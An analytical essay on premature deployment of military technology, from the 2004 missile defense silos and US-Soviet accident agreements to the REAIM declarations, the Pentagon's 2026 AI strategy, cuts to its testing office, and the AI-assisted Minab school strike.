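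Crews lowered the first interceptor into its silo at Fort Greely in July 2004, with no further intercept attempt beforehand. In the next two tests, in December 2004 and February 2005, the interceptor failed to leave the ground. An interceptor like those in the silos first hit a target in September 2006. The Government Accountability Office later reported that interceptors already in place might contain unreliable parts, and the Pentagon planned to remove and refit those interceptors.

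This deployment was premature by the usual American standard, since the military normally completes realistic operational tests before relying on a weapon. Supporters reasonably argued that engineers need real silos to test a complete system, and that a president facing a missile attack would rather have a doubtful interceptor than none. A miss would leave the country no worse off, unless the president had taken a risk in the belief that the interceptor would work. But the early start meant that engineers had to correct faults in missiles that were already underground.

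### Three explanations for the haste

Pressure from a major rival explains little about the 2004 deployment. The United States was not racing Russia or China to field a national missile defense. Russia wanted to keep the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and its defense of Moscow was decades old. In 1967, however, the Joint Chiefs had argued openly for matching the Soviets.

The threat from smaller states better explains why officials wanted to deploy before the tests were finished. Burr describes the Clinton-era plan as ostensibly a response to countries such as North Korea and Iraq, and Wolfowitz spoke of defending against "limited missile attacks". North Korea had launched a long-range rocket over Japan in 1998. If officials thought such a country might soon be able to reach an American city, they had reason not to wait. But this fear does not explain the 2004 deadline, and a similar argument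 about China had hidden other motives in 1967. Krepon warns that missile defense is especially suited to hidden agendas because its symbolic value can far exceed what it can do.

Domestic politics probably helped to set the date. Bush had promised a missile defense during his campaign, Republicans in Congress applauded the plan, and 2004 was an election year. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that Bush chose the year for electoral reasons. Most likely, officials wanted the defense because they feared smaller states, and a political commitment made them unwilling to wait for better test results.

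Burr wrote in 2000 that domestic critics of missile defense were less influential than they had been 30 years before, when scientists and senators forced Nixon to cut Safeguard back. After June 2002, critics also could no longer appeal to the ABM Treaty to slow the program.

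## Soviet-American accident agreements, 1963 to 1989

While Washington and Moscow argued over missile defense, they made a series of agreements that did not limit their weapons. The ABM Treaty lasted 30 years, and some of these agreements are still in force more than two decades after it ended. They are the closest historical parallels to Paragraph 8, because the governments that signed them meant to keep competing and wanted to make the competition less dangerous. But none of the agreements included a warning that moving slowly would bring a military disadvantage, so they are evidence about the other part of Paragraph 8, the proposal that rivals exchange what they know about safety.

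### The hotline and the 1971 agreement

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, some messages between President Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev took hours to arrive. Both governments had already proposed a direct link at stalled United Nations disarmament talks. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) reports that they moved the subject into private channels after the crisis. They signed the hotline agreement on June 20, 1963. The line connected teletype machines, not telephones. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Americans wanted to reserve it for emergencies that moved too fast for normal diplomacy. Kennedy (1963) called it "a limited but practical step forward".

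The hotline proved useful in June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, during the Six-Day War. President Johnson used it to tell Aleksey Kosygin that American carrier planes were flying to help the ship. Soviet officers who saw the planes on radar might otherwise have thought the United States was joining the war.

The next agreement came out of the arms talks that began in 1969. The Soviets wanted safeguards against unauthorized launches, joint action if a third country attacked, and restrictions on submarines and nuclear-armed aircraft. The Americans wanted each side to notify the other about nuclear accidents, interference with warning systems, and missile launches in the other's direction. The agreement they signed on September 30, 1971, contains all three American requests. It leaves out the restrictions the Soviets wanted on submarines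 and aircraft, which were the only proposals that would have constrained how either side used its forces.

In the first article, each government also promised to maintain and improve, "as it deems necessary", its safeguards against accidental or unauthorized use. Paragraph 8 gives signatories the same kind of discretion.

### The collisions

The Soviet navy mostly stayed near home until the mid-1960s, when its ships began following American carriers around the world. According to naval historian David Winkler's *Conflict and Cooperation* (Naval History and Heritage Command, 1996), Soviet crews aimed weapons at American ships, fired flares, shone searchlights at them and steered dangerously close while the ships were launching planes or taking on supplies. American jets flew low over Soviet ships. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, who later headed the US Navy, called it "an extremely dangerous, but exhilarating,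 running game of chicken" and admitted that both sides played.

On May 10, 1967, a Soviet destroyer collided with the American destroyer USS *Walker* in the Sea of Japan. Another Soviet destroyer hit the *Walker* the next day. Gerald Ford, then the leader of the House Republicans, proposed that the government consider letting the navy open fire in such cases. In April 1968, President Johnson instead offered the Soviets talks on safety at sea. The following month, a Soviet bomber making low passes near the carrier USS *Essex* crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its whole crew. The Soviets did not accept the offer of talks until November 1970.

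The Soviet Union may have finally done so partly because its navy had grown too fast. At a reception in Leningrad in October 1971, a senior Soviet captain explained the problem to Robert Congdon, an American delegate. The navy had to choose between retraining older officers, who had learned on coastal patrol craft, and promoting younger ones who had trained on the new missile ships. It promoted the younger ones, and some of its captains were now in their early thirties. The navy feared that they lacked the maturity and skill to handle their ships safely, so it had invited the Americans to "implement some controls".

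Congdon told this story two decades later, and Winkler lists other Soviet motives, including a wish for prestige and concern for a vulnerable merchant fleet. But if the story is right, the Soviet navy had deployed ships before their crews were ready, which is close to premature deployment. It responded by asking the United States for traffic rules at sea while it continued to build ships.

### The rules

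The two navies needed only two nine-day sessions to negotiate the Incidents at Sea agreement, which they signed in Moscow on May 25, 1972. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, says the talks went quickly because naval staffs treated them as a practical discussion and kept politics out. Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, goes through the 1972 agreement's articles, many of which address a particular kind of harassment.

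| What crews had been doing | What the agreement required |
|---|---|
| Cutting in on carriers during flight operations | Keep well clear of ships that are launching or recovering aircraft |
| Aiming weapons at ships | No simulated attacks |
| Firing flares | Launch nothing in the direction of passing ships |
| Shining searchlights | Do not light up another ship's bridge |
| Buzzing ships with jets | Approach with caution, and no aerobatics overhead |

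Each side also promised to give notice, usually three to five days ahead, of anything at sea that might endanger ships or planes. These warnings mark an area to avoid but need not reveal that the hazard is a missile test.

The hardest argument was over the Soviet demand for a fixed minimum distance between ships. The Americans refused, partly because they needed to get close to Soviet ships to gather intelligence, and partly because they did not want to set a precedent for wider talks on the law of the sea. The final text requires a ship on surveillance to stay far enough away to avoid a collision, but leaves the exact distance to its captain.

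"Far enough" is as vague as "timely" or "premature", but the two navies set up a way to argue about particular cases. They reported incidents to each other through their naval attachés, and officers met every year to review them. The first review led to a 1973 protocol banning simulated attacks on merchant ships and other nonmilitary vessels.

### How the annual reviews worked

The reviews stayed out of the news, which made it easier to admit a mistake. Peter Schoette, an American diplomat who attended two of them in the 1980s, recalled in a U.S. Naval Institute article that a Soviet admiral admitted a Soviet pilot had broken the rules and would be punished. Schoette thought nothing like that had ever happened in arms control talks.

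In April 1980, four months after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the US Navy sent the USS *Harlan County* to watch Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. Within a month the Americans counted eight incidents, and the head of the US Navy considered postponing the review planned for May. A Pentagon lawyer, M. J. Cifrino, objected that the review was the place to complain about violations. The Americans went to Moscow but turned down the lavish entertainment outside the city. Their hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan, according to Winkler's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (2022).

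Both navies changed their behavior because of the meetings. Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1983 that when the Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at a review, "those practices stopped". The Soviets complained about how American fighters approached their bombers, and the Americans changed their procedures. This is the best evidence that rivals can exchange safety lessons. But the lessons concerned behavior each side could already see, so neither had to reveal how its ships or weapons worked.

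### What happened to the number of incidents

Two years after the agreement took effect, incidents had fallen from 100 a year to 40, according to Pedrozo. He took the figures from an article by a retired admiral, Eric McVadon, and does not say what counted as an incident or who counted them. His account also puts the *Walker* collisions in the wrong year. The exact numbers are therefore doubtful, but other sources close to the agreement also report a decline. Lehman said in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s, and the Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016) describes a substantial drop in the first decade.

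The agreement may not deserve all the credit. It was part of a general easing of tension, and leaders who wanted better relations could have restrained their captains without signing anything. A harder test came in October 1973, when nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean during a war between Israel and its neighbors. The superpowers supported opposite sides, and the United States put its nuclear forces on a higher alert. Pedrozo reports no serious incidents between the two fleets, which suggests that good relations alone had not been preventing collisions.

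The agreement did not settle who could sail where. In February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships that had entered waters off Crimea, where the Soviets claimed the right to exclude them. Zhang argues in *Beyond Competition* that the agreement did not ease tension and only changed the form of the confrontation. That seems fair about the rivalry as a whole, but the change was still worthwhile for sailors on ships like the *Walker*.

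### The war scare of 1983

On September 1, 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, which had strayed over Soviet territory, and killed all 269 people on board. The Incidents at Sea agreement had no bearing on the decision to shoot, but when Soviet ships interfered with the American search for the wreckage, the US Navy complained under the agreement and the interference stopped.

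Later that month, a new Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that it was a false alarm and told his superiors so. He was right. The system had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches. Petrov later said that the Soviets had rushed the system into service to keep up with a similar American one, and that he knew it was unreliable.

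In the 1971 agreement, each side had promised to notify the other immediately if its warning system detected unidentified objects that could create a risk of nuclear war. But a missile from the United States would have arrived in about half an hour, and a Soviet officer who believed the alarm would have been unlikely to want to ask the Americans about it. In November 1983, a NATO exercise called Able Archer rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons, and some Soviet forces went on alert. Historians disagree about how close the two sides came to war. Chatham House reviewed incidents from this and other decades and concluded that individuals had several times prevented disaster, often by disobeying protocol, and that the popular image of the hotline gives a false sense of security.

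The accident agreements did not reduce the pressure to deploy systems before they were reliable. The clearest example is the false alarm Stanislav Petrov handled in 1983. The Soviets had fielded an unreliable warning system because of American progress, and nothing they had signed since 1963 gave them a reason to test it longer.

### The agreements of 1984 to 1989

More agreements of the same kind followed the scare. In July 1984 the two governments added facsimile machines to the hotline, so that leaders could send maps and charts. In September 1987 they agreed to open a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in each capital. Leaders kept the hotline for emergencies, while the centers' staff handled routine notices around the clock.

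The 1971 agreement required notice of a missile launch only if the missile would go beyond the country's borders toward the other side, so the Soviets could test a missile across Siberia without notifying the United States. In May 1988 each side agreed to give at least 24 hours' notice of any launch of a long-range ballistic missile from land or a submarine, including the planned date, launch area and impact area. Alberque and colleagues report that the United States and Russia still observe this agreement. A later plan for a joint center to share launch data was more intrusive, and it failed because of disputes over missile defense and a lack of trust. Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest, clearly defined agreements last longer.

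The 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities extended the idea to armies and air forces. It covered troops who cross a border by mistake, lasers that could injure people or damage equipment, interference with command networks, and movements in areas both sides had marked for special caution. Military officers led the negotiations for the first time, according to CISAC's *Reducing the Risk of Dangerous Military Activities*.

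In these years, risk-reduction agreements usually accompanied arms control, although critics fear that they take its place. The superpowers signed a partial ban on nuclear tests within two months of the hotline agreement, and the first missile limits the day after the Incidents at Sea agreement. They signed a treaty abolishing intermediate-range missiles three months after agreeing to set up the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which then carried that treaty's notifications. The risk-reduction agreements did not necessarily cause the arms control agreements, since the same crises and improvements in relations encouraged both.

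### Telling the Soviets about nuclear locks

Rules for ships required little technical openness. Openness was a harder question for permissive action links, the coded locks that American engineers developed in the early 1960s to stop anyone without the code from arming a nuclear weapon. Members of Congress had toured bases in Europe and worried about how few Americans guarded the warheads there, some of which were already mounted on allied planes. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered locks for the American nuclear weapons in NATO countries.

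His officials then had to decide how much to tell Moscow. An unauthorized Soviet launch would kill Americans, so the United States would be safer if Soviet weapons had locks too. But detailed designs could show the Soviets how American warheads worked or how to disable them. The administration made the idea public but kept the designs secret. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks in a speech at a conference in Michigan, apparently hoping the Soviets would copy them. Soviet engineers later built locking devices, though it is unclear how much the American example influenced them.

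The first locks on nuclear weapons were fairly simple, and a country could benefit just from knowing that a rival had found them practical. Later versions were built deep into the warhead, which made them harder to bypass and harder to explain without giving away its design. When Chinese officials asked for help with such locks in the 1990s, the Clinton administration refused because it feared revealing too much about American weapons.

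Militaries would probably make the same distinction with AI. An army could tell a rival that it tests its image-recognition software in snow, because that advice is useful and reveals little. It would be much less willing to say that its own software mistakes snow-covered buses for tanks, since an enemy could exploit the flaw until someone fixed it. Militaries often have the most reason to hide the most valuable lessons about failure.

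The locks are also evidence on whether safety makes deployment easier to justify. They met a serious objection to keeping American warheads with allied forces, and by the end of the 1960s the United States had about 7,000 nuclear weapons in Europe. That fits the risk compensation in Stafford and colleagues' model. However, the buildup had started before the locks existed, so they probably made a large arsenal easier to defend politically rather than causing it. The locks clearly improved the safety of the weapons that would have been there anyway.

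### Safer fleets that kept growing

The Federation of American Scientists notes that the Incidents at Sea agreement did not directly affect the size, weapons or structure of either navy. The Soviets kept building an ocean-going fleet in the 1970s. Lehman, who praised the agreement in 1983, was then expanding the US Navy to almost 600 ships. By common estimates, the Soviet nuclear stockpile grew roughly tenfold between the 1963 hotline agreement and 1986, to about 40,000 warheads. The American total fell after 1967, but the number of American warheads on long-range missiles rose.

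Pedrozo suggests that an accident agreement could encourage a buildup. He opposed one with China in 2012 partly because it would treat the Chinese navy as the equal of the American one, and the prestige might win the Chinese navy a larger share of its country's military budget. The Soviet navy valued such recognition, but its expansion began years before the 1972 agreement, and there is no sign that the agreement accelerated it.

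If a navy fielded a robotic patrol boat a year before its trials were complete, rules like those of 1972 might keep the boat from ramming a rival's ship, and an annual review would give officers somewhere to discuss a collision if one happened. Neither would require the navy to finish the trials. The rules could still delay the boat's deployment indirectly by giving testers something definite to test. If the boat could not tell when a carrier was launching planes, it could not obey the rule to keep clear, and a test director would have a better reason to hold it back than the word "premature".

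## After 2023: later declarations and the Pentagon's AI strategy

At the next REAIM summit, in Seoul in September 2024, governments endorsed the Blueprint for Action. A smaller group endorsed the Pathways to Action at the following summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Neither text repeats Paragraph 8's warning about slow adoption or uses the word "premature". Both cite the Call to Action and build on it, so the governments never withdrew the 2023 warning.

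### The 2024 and 2026 texts

The REAIM Blueprint (2024) recognized "risks of an arms race, miscalculation, escalation and lowering threshold of conflict". This is closer to a security dilemma than the disadvantage described in Paragraph 8, because an arms race requires at least two states. The Blueprint traced these risks to causes such as design flaws, biased data, misuse and the interaction of AI applications with regional conflicts, but did not mention governments hurrying because they fear falling behind.

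The governments also stressed that efforts to make military AI responsible "do not hamper" research, development, experimentation or innovation. This is doubtful, because a six-month trial delays a weapon by six months unless something else is already delaying it. An official who wants to skip the trial could still cite the statement as a promise, and it would support their case better than Paragraph 8, in which governments at least admitted that early adoption could do harm. A test director could reply that the list leaves out deployment. On testing, the governments committed only to further discussion of measures such as rigorous test protocols.

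The Pathways to Action are more specific. The REAIM governments that endorsed them invited states to consider risk assessments before deploying a system, and to write requirements for robust testing into their doctrine and procurement. Operators should train on a system before using it in operations, and militaries should link each system to the uses for which they have tested it. A program that passed trials by finding tanks in a desert would then need new trials before an army used it in a snowy city. Like the 1972 rules for ships, this gives a test director something specific to cite.

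The governments also warned of "fast capability advances that may outpace assurance methods", including artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. A military can avoid the problem in Paragraph 8, premature adoption, by waiting until the tests are finished, but if capabilities outpace assurance, nobody may know which tests to run. Waiting then helps only if researchers use the time to develop better methods, and the governments called for such research in another paragraph.

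Most of the text's verbs are still mild. States should "consider" risk assessments and "promote" testing, and confidence-building measures are voluntary. The text sets no standard for passing the tests and no limit on deployment, and it no longer mentions an arms race.

### Who endorsed the three texts

| Summit | Text | States that endorsed it | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
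| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 at the summit, 45 by July | No | No |

The totals for the first two summits come from RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). CFR puts both totals at about sixty, so support may not have grown between 2023 and 2024.

The drop in signatories in 2026 is clearer. Only 35 of the 85 countries at A Coruña signed during the summit, according to *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn. RSIS counted 40 three weeks later. The list in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, later grew to 45 countries, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Pakistan and Ukraine. Russia and Israel are not on it.

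When almost every government signs a declaration, a signature is weak evidence of whether a government is determined to arm, as in Baliga and Sjöström's game. Signatures on a text that half the governments refuse could be stronger evidence if those that refused were mostly the ones determined to arm, but governments had many other reasons for refusing.

### Why governments refused

No government has officially explained its decision, according to Just Security's *Artificial Urgency* (2026). The best-known explanation came from Ruben Brekelmans, the defense minister of the Netherlands, which signed. He told Reuters that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible restrictions but did not want to limit themselves compared with their adversaries.

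In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint. Jervis's hunters have a better chance of cooperating, because each will stay at his post if he trusts the others to stay at theirs. If military AI is a prisoner's dilemma, trust is not enough, and governments would need an agreement that changes what each gains by racing. Brekelmans did not go that far, but he said that Russia and China were moving very fast, which made it more urgent both to develop AI and to keep working on its responsible use. A minister from the country that launched REAIM was thus repeating both halves of Paragraph 8, this time naming the rivals.

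Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies also made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. CFR adds that governments unsure of their future relations with Washington find it hard to commit to principles that a great power might oppose. Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Just Security also links the absences to the more prescriptive text. That may partly explain them, but China had already declined to endorse the much vaguer Blueprint.

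States often gave more mundane reasons for not endorsing the first two texts. Afina's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* summarizes five regional consultations held in 2025. Some governments did not want to sign before they had a national policy on military AI. A few first saw the Blueprint when they arrived at the summit. Several Latin American states feared that its wording on nuclear weapons could legitimize those weapons. Many preferred to negotiate at the United Nations, and some had too few diplomats to follow both processes. RSIS doubts that the UN talks drew support away from REAIM, since the Netherlands and South Korea also sponsored the UN resolutions. But a small foreign ministry may support both processes and have enough staff for only one.

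Afina also records a deeper disagreement over the word "responsible". Some governments wanted the talks to focus on preventing more lethal weapons. Others thought the nature of modern warfare made pursuing military AI a "responsible" imperative, as long as states followed international law. For the second group, slow adoption is a failure of duty as well as a military disadvantage.

### The January 2026 memorandum

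The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, issued a new AI strategy on January 9, less than four weeks before the summit in A Coruña. The strategy is a six-page memorandum from the secretary, Pete Hegseth, to senior Pentagon leaders.

Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins". Officials had to accept his judgment that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Paragraph 8 had covered much the same two risks. Hegseth decided in advance, for every system, which was greater, a judgment the governments in The Hague had left to each military.

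He did not define "alignment", which AI researchers use to mean how closely a system's behavior matches what its makers and users intend. A poorly aligned program might complete a task in a way its user would have forbidden. Misalignment is only one of the faults that testing can reveal, so the sentence is not literally an instruction to skip tests. Other parts of the memorandum matter more for testing.

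The strategy has seven leading projects, ranging from office software to combat. One gives the department's three million military and civilian personnel access to commercial AI models. Another develops AI agents to help manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out the "kill chain", the steps between finding a target and attacking it. Each project has one accountable leader and had to give users a first demonstration within six months.

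### Thirty days to deploy a new model

Hegseth told the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange with vendors to have the latest models deployable within 30 days of public release. The Pentagon is to treat a vendor's ability to meet this schedule as a primary criterion when it buys models.

Suppose a company releases a new model every 90 days and military testers need 60 days to examine each one. If they start on the day of release, troops have the newest model for only 30 days before the next one replaces it. With a 30-day limit, they have it for 60 days. The testers could meet the limit by getting the model before its release, automating more trials, testing only what has changed, or dropping some trials. Only dropping trials would be premature deployment, and Hegseth did not say which method he wanted.

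Replacing models frequently causes another problem even if the testers finish on time. An analyst who has learned that one model confuses fuel trucks with missile launchers may not know which objects the next model confuses. Trial results from the old model also do not fully apply to the new one.

### Rewards for speed

The AI office must measure how quickly each leading project fields and updates its systems ("deployment velocity" and cycle time) and report the results monthly to the deputy secretary. It also ranks a wider group of AI projects by speed and impact. Future funding is to depend mainly on how much people use a system and on its effect on military missions.

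Janet Abou-Elias and William Hartung of the Quincy Institute, which favors a more restrained American foreign policy, object to these measures in *The Pentagon's AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*. They write that the Pentagon measures success by the rate of adoption and not by reliability or performance. That is overstated, because mission impact is a kind of performance, but Hegseth did not ask for a count of errors or failures. A late trial will make a manager look slow in next month's report, but fielding a flawed system will hurt the manager only if the flaw shows up in the impact figures.

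### Testing as a blocker, and the board that can waive rules

In a passage on taking a "wartime approach", Hegseth ordered officials to eliminate "blockers" to data sharing, test and evaluation, certification, contracting and other activities. This could mean removing whatever slows testing, such as a shortage of test ranges, or treating testing itself as an obstacle. The sentence ends by referring to "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which favors the second reading, though an official could defend either.

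The memorandum also creates a monthly "Barrier Removal Board", which can waive requirements that do not come from statute. These include the Pentagon's own rules, such as its ethical principles for AI. Those principles come from a 2020 memorandum by an earlier secretary, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office. The board cannot set aside Congress's rule that major weapons programs must complete initial operational testing before full production. The under secretary for research and engineering sets up the board and, since August 2025, has also supervised the AI office. The same official is responsible for both speeding up AI projects and deciding which internal rules they can ignore. Hegseth did not require the board to publish its waivers, so outsiders can't easily tell how many concern testing.

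Hegseth also changed what the Pentagon meant by "responsible AI". In a 2022 plan, officials had argued that responsible AI would speed up adoption because soldiers would hesitate less to use systems they trusted. The 2026 memorandum defines it mainly as AI without ideological "tuning" or vendor restrictions on lawful military use.

### The case for moving faster

Delay can also harm troops. In November 2025 Hegseth said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Acquisition risk is the chance that a weapon won't work as well as its buyers expected. Operational risk is the danger to troops who have to fight without it, or with something worse. If a drone defense that works four times out of five is kept in a warehouse until its last trial, soldiers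 may die from attacks it could have stopped.

Flournoy, who served under a Democratic president, also wanted the Pentagon to speed up. She thought the government struggled to adopt new technology quickly and at scale, partly because it employed too few technical experts. More experts could make both adoption and testing faster.

Whether Hegseth's reasoning works depends partly on how likely a new system is to have a hidden defect and how quickly users would notice it. Suppose a program sorts 1,000 images a day and gets ten wrong, and a new version would get only five wrong. Keeping the old version in use during a 60-day trial then means 300 avoidable errors. But the new version might have a hidden defect that would cause 200 extra errors a day if a trial didn't catch it first. If users take 60 days to notice the defect, it causes 12,000 extra errors, and skipping the trial reduces errors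 on average only if the chance of such a defect is below about 2.4%. If they notice within five days and go back to the old version, it causes 1,000 extra errors, and the threshold rises to about 23%.

Fast feedback is therefore important to the memorandum's case, and Hegseth asked for feedback from operators "within days not years". That is realistic for a program that drafts letters, because the person who asked for the letter can read it. The memorandum applies the same preference for speed to targeting programs, whose mistakes are harder to see. If a targeting program identifies the wrong building and a missile destroys it, the strike may look like a success until someone learns who was inside.

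The Pentagon may also be able to go faster by testing differently. An early test can save time if it finds a flaw before engineers build the rest of the system around it. In December 2025 GAO recommended that the Pentagon involve testers from the start of a program, test in repeated small rounds and keep asking users for their views. The Pentagon agreed fully with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly with five, and rejected one.

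### Objections to the memorandum

Abou-Elias and Hartung think the strategy rests on an old American habit of equating better technology with security. In the Vietnam War, General William Westmoreland believed new electronics would transform the battlefield, but the Viet Cong found simple countermeasures. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Pentagon and its contractors claimed that one laser-guided bomb could destroy one target. Auditors found that aircraft had dropped an average of 11 tons of guided bombs and 44 tons of unguided ones per target destroyed. These examples are good reasons to measure how a weapon performs in combat before believing its supporters. They don't show that waiting would have been better, since American forces learned much of this by using the weapons.

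Just Security objects more broadly that marketing and public boasting by governments have "fabricated a fear of falling behind". It calls such boasting "AI peacocking" and cites the American strategy as an example. It also argues that procurement is slow partly because it includes checks that a system is fit for service, so a government that shortens the process loses chances to find faults.

The point about procurement is stronger than the claim that the fear of falling behind is fabricated. AI in general has improved too quickly for a military to dismiss that risk, even if vendors exaggerate it. But a capable general-purpose model may be unreliable at a particular military task, and a military can find this out by testing the model on that task.

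The memorandum could also affect rivals. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, states cut safety most when they are hostile and believe that a small lead will decide the race. Hegseth said publicly that speed wins. His statement gives foreign generals more reason to hurry than Paragraph 8 does, because it is part of a government's orders to its own forces.

### Fewer independent testers

Before he issued the AI strategy, Hegseth had cut the office that checks whether American weapons work. Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, partly because of problems with weapons like the DIVAD gun. The military services run most tests. The office approves their plans, watches the tests and reports to the secretary and Congress, so its staff do not depend on the managers whose weapons they judge.

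On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, and to end all contractor support within seven days (Military Times, *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*, 2025). He said a review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the deployment of "the best systems to the warfighter". The department expected to save more than $300 million a year.

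The office had 126 authorized civilian posts before the order, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The department later restored some posts. The figures for the main surviving units come from GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026).

| Authorized civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
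|---|---|---|---|
| Whole office | 126 | 30 | 45 |
| Land warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Cyber testing had almost recovered by January, while land warfare had lost about three-quarters of its posts. The order also eliminated a unit that handled emerging technologies and other subjects.

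The number of weapons programs the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, though some of the programs dropped had finished testing, merged or been canceled. The "middle tier", a faster route for buying weapons that skips some of the usual steps, is more worrying for AI. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts. Staff told GAO that the services could use this route to avoid certain operational and live-fire tests. They also said they had more programs than before, including some in fields they did not know well.

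In a letter to Hegseth on the U.S. Senate's website (2026), members of the two armed services committees asked for the studies behind the cuts. They wrote that the department had not supplied any justification by May 2026, and complained that it had removed all the office's unclassified annual reports from its website by the end of July. There is now less evidence available for judging whether testing got worse after 2025.

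None of this shows that a military service skipped a test. GAO found a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults, but Military Times notes that GAO did not confirm any such case. Most of the office's work also concerns ships, aircraft and missiles, so the cuts are only indirect evidence about AI.

### Responsible AI on paper and in practice

GAO's October report deals with AI directly. The Pentagon counted 378 uses of AI in February 2026, including automatic target recognition. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office in charge of their responsible use had filled three of its ten authorized posts at the time. That month, the governments that endorsed the Pathways to Action encouraged states to appoint officials for this work.

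Officials also acknowledged that weapons and other projects did not always closely follow the Pentagon's AI guidelines, Eisner (2026) reported for NPR in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. The guidelines also cover subjects such as training and policy, so a departure from them is not necessarily a missed test. GAO recommended that the AI office give its forum for discussing such problems clear roles and a regular schedule, and address its staffing needs. It argued that troops would adopt AI more quickly if they could be confident in it, and did not recommend slowing down.

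### The strike on a school in Minab

Missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on February 28, 2026, seven weeks after the memorandum and on the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a UN mission reported 157 deaths and said there were grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime. The article also cites a Bloomberg report that Maven, an American military AI system, had recommended the site as a target.

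Pentagon investigators blamed the US strike on an Iranian elementary school on faulty intelligence, outdated images and overreliance on AI, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting. Analysts had identified the site as a military facility years before. Commercial satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly colored walls and a soccer field. American analysts recorded the change in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database.

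Some staff at US Central Command, which directed the operation, had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information about possible targets, and apparently relied on it to do so. A spokesperson for Palantir, which supplies the system, replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence.

The strike is the best-documented failure in 2026 involving a fielded AI system, but nobody has shown that skipped testing caused it. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so AI's exact role remains unresolved. One known error was an outdated database, which could have misled human planners even without AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a newsletter hostile to the administration, cites Bloomberg's finding that staffing cuts also contributed. Retired general David Petraeus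 said he believed a human had made the final decision.

Maven is also a poor example of a rushed product, because the Pentagon started the project in 2017 and nothing in these reports connects the strike to a new model fielded under the 30-day target. The failure looks more like the automation bias that Horowitz described. Realistic trials might have exposed the misunderstanding. Testers could have entered an old record of a military site alongside a recent photograph of a playground, then checked whether the software flagged the conflict and, if it didn't, whether the staff noticed. The published accounts do not say whether anyone ran such a trial.

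Central Command later tightened its targeting procedures and made more use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The software could help if it compares old records with new images, but the original problem could recur if officers again assume that it will catch what they miss.

### Whether Paragraph 8 caused the acceleration

The memorandum does not mention REAIM or the Call to Action. Hegseth cited an executive order by President Trump and the administration's AI Action Plan, and he attributed the race to the pace of commercial AI in the United States. He referred to adversaries, but the six-page memorandum names no rival country. Hegseth could have been influenced by the Call to Action without citing it, but he had little need of it to justify speed.

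The acceleration also began years before 2023. The Pentagon started Maven in 2017 and opened a joint AI center in 2018. In that year's AI strategy, officials already wrote of "seizing the initiative to lead the world" in military AI, as MeriTalk reported. In 2022 officials expected safeguards to speed up adoption, and in their 2023 strategy they still wanted to adopt AI both responsibly and rapidly. Their treatment of caution changed sharply in 2025 and 2026, under a new administration that also declined to endorse the third REAIM text. The change of government fits those dates much better than a declaration from February 2023 does.

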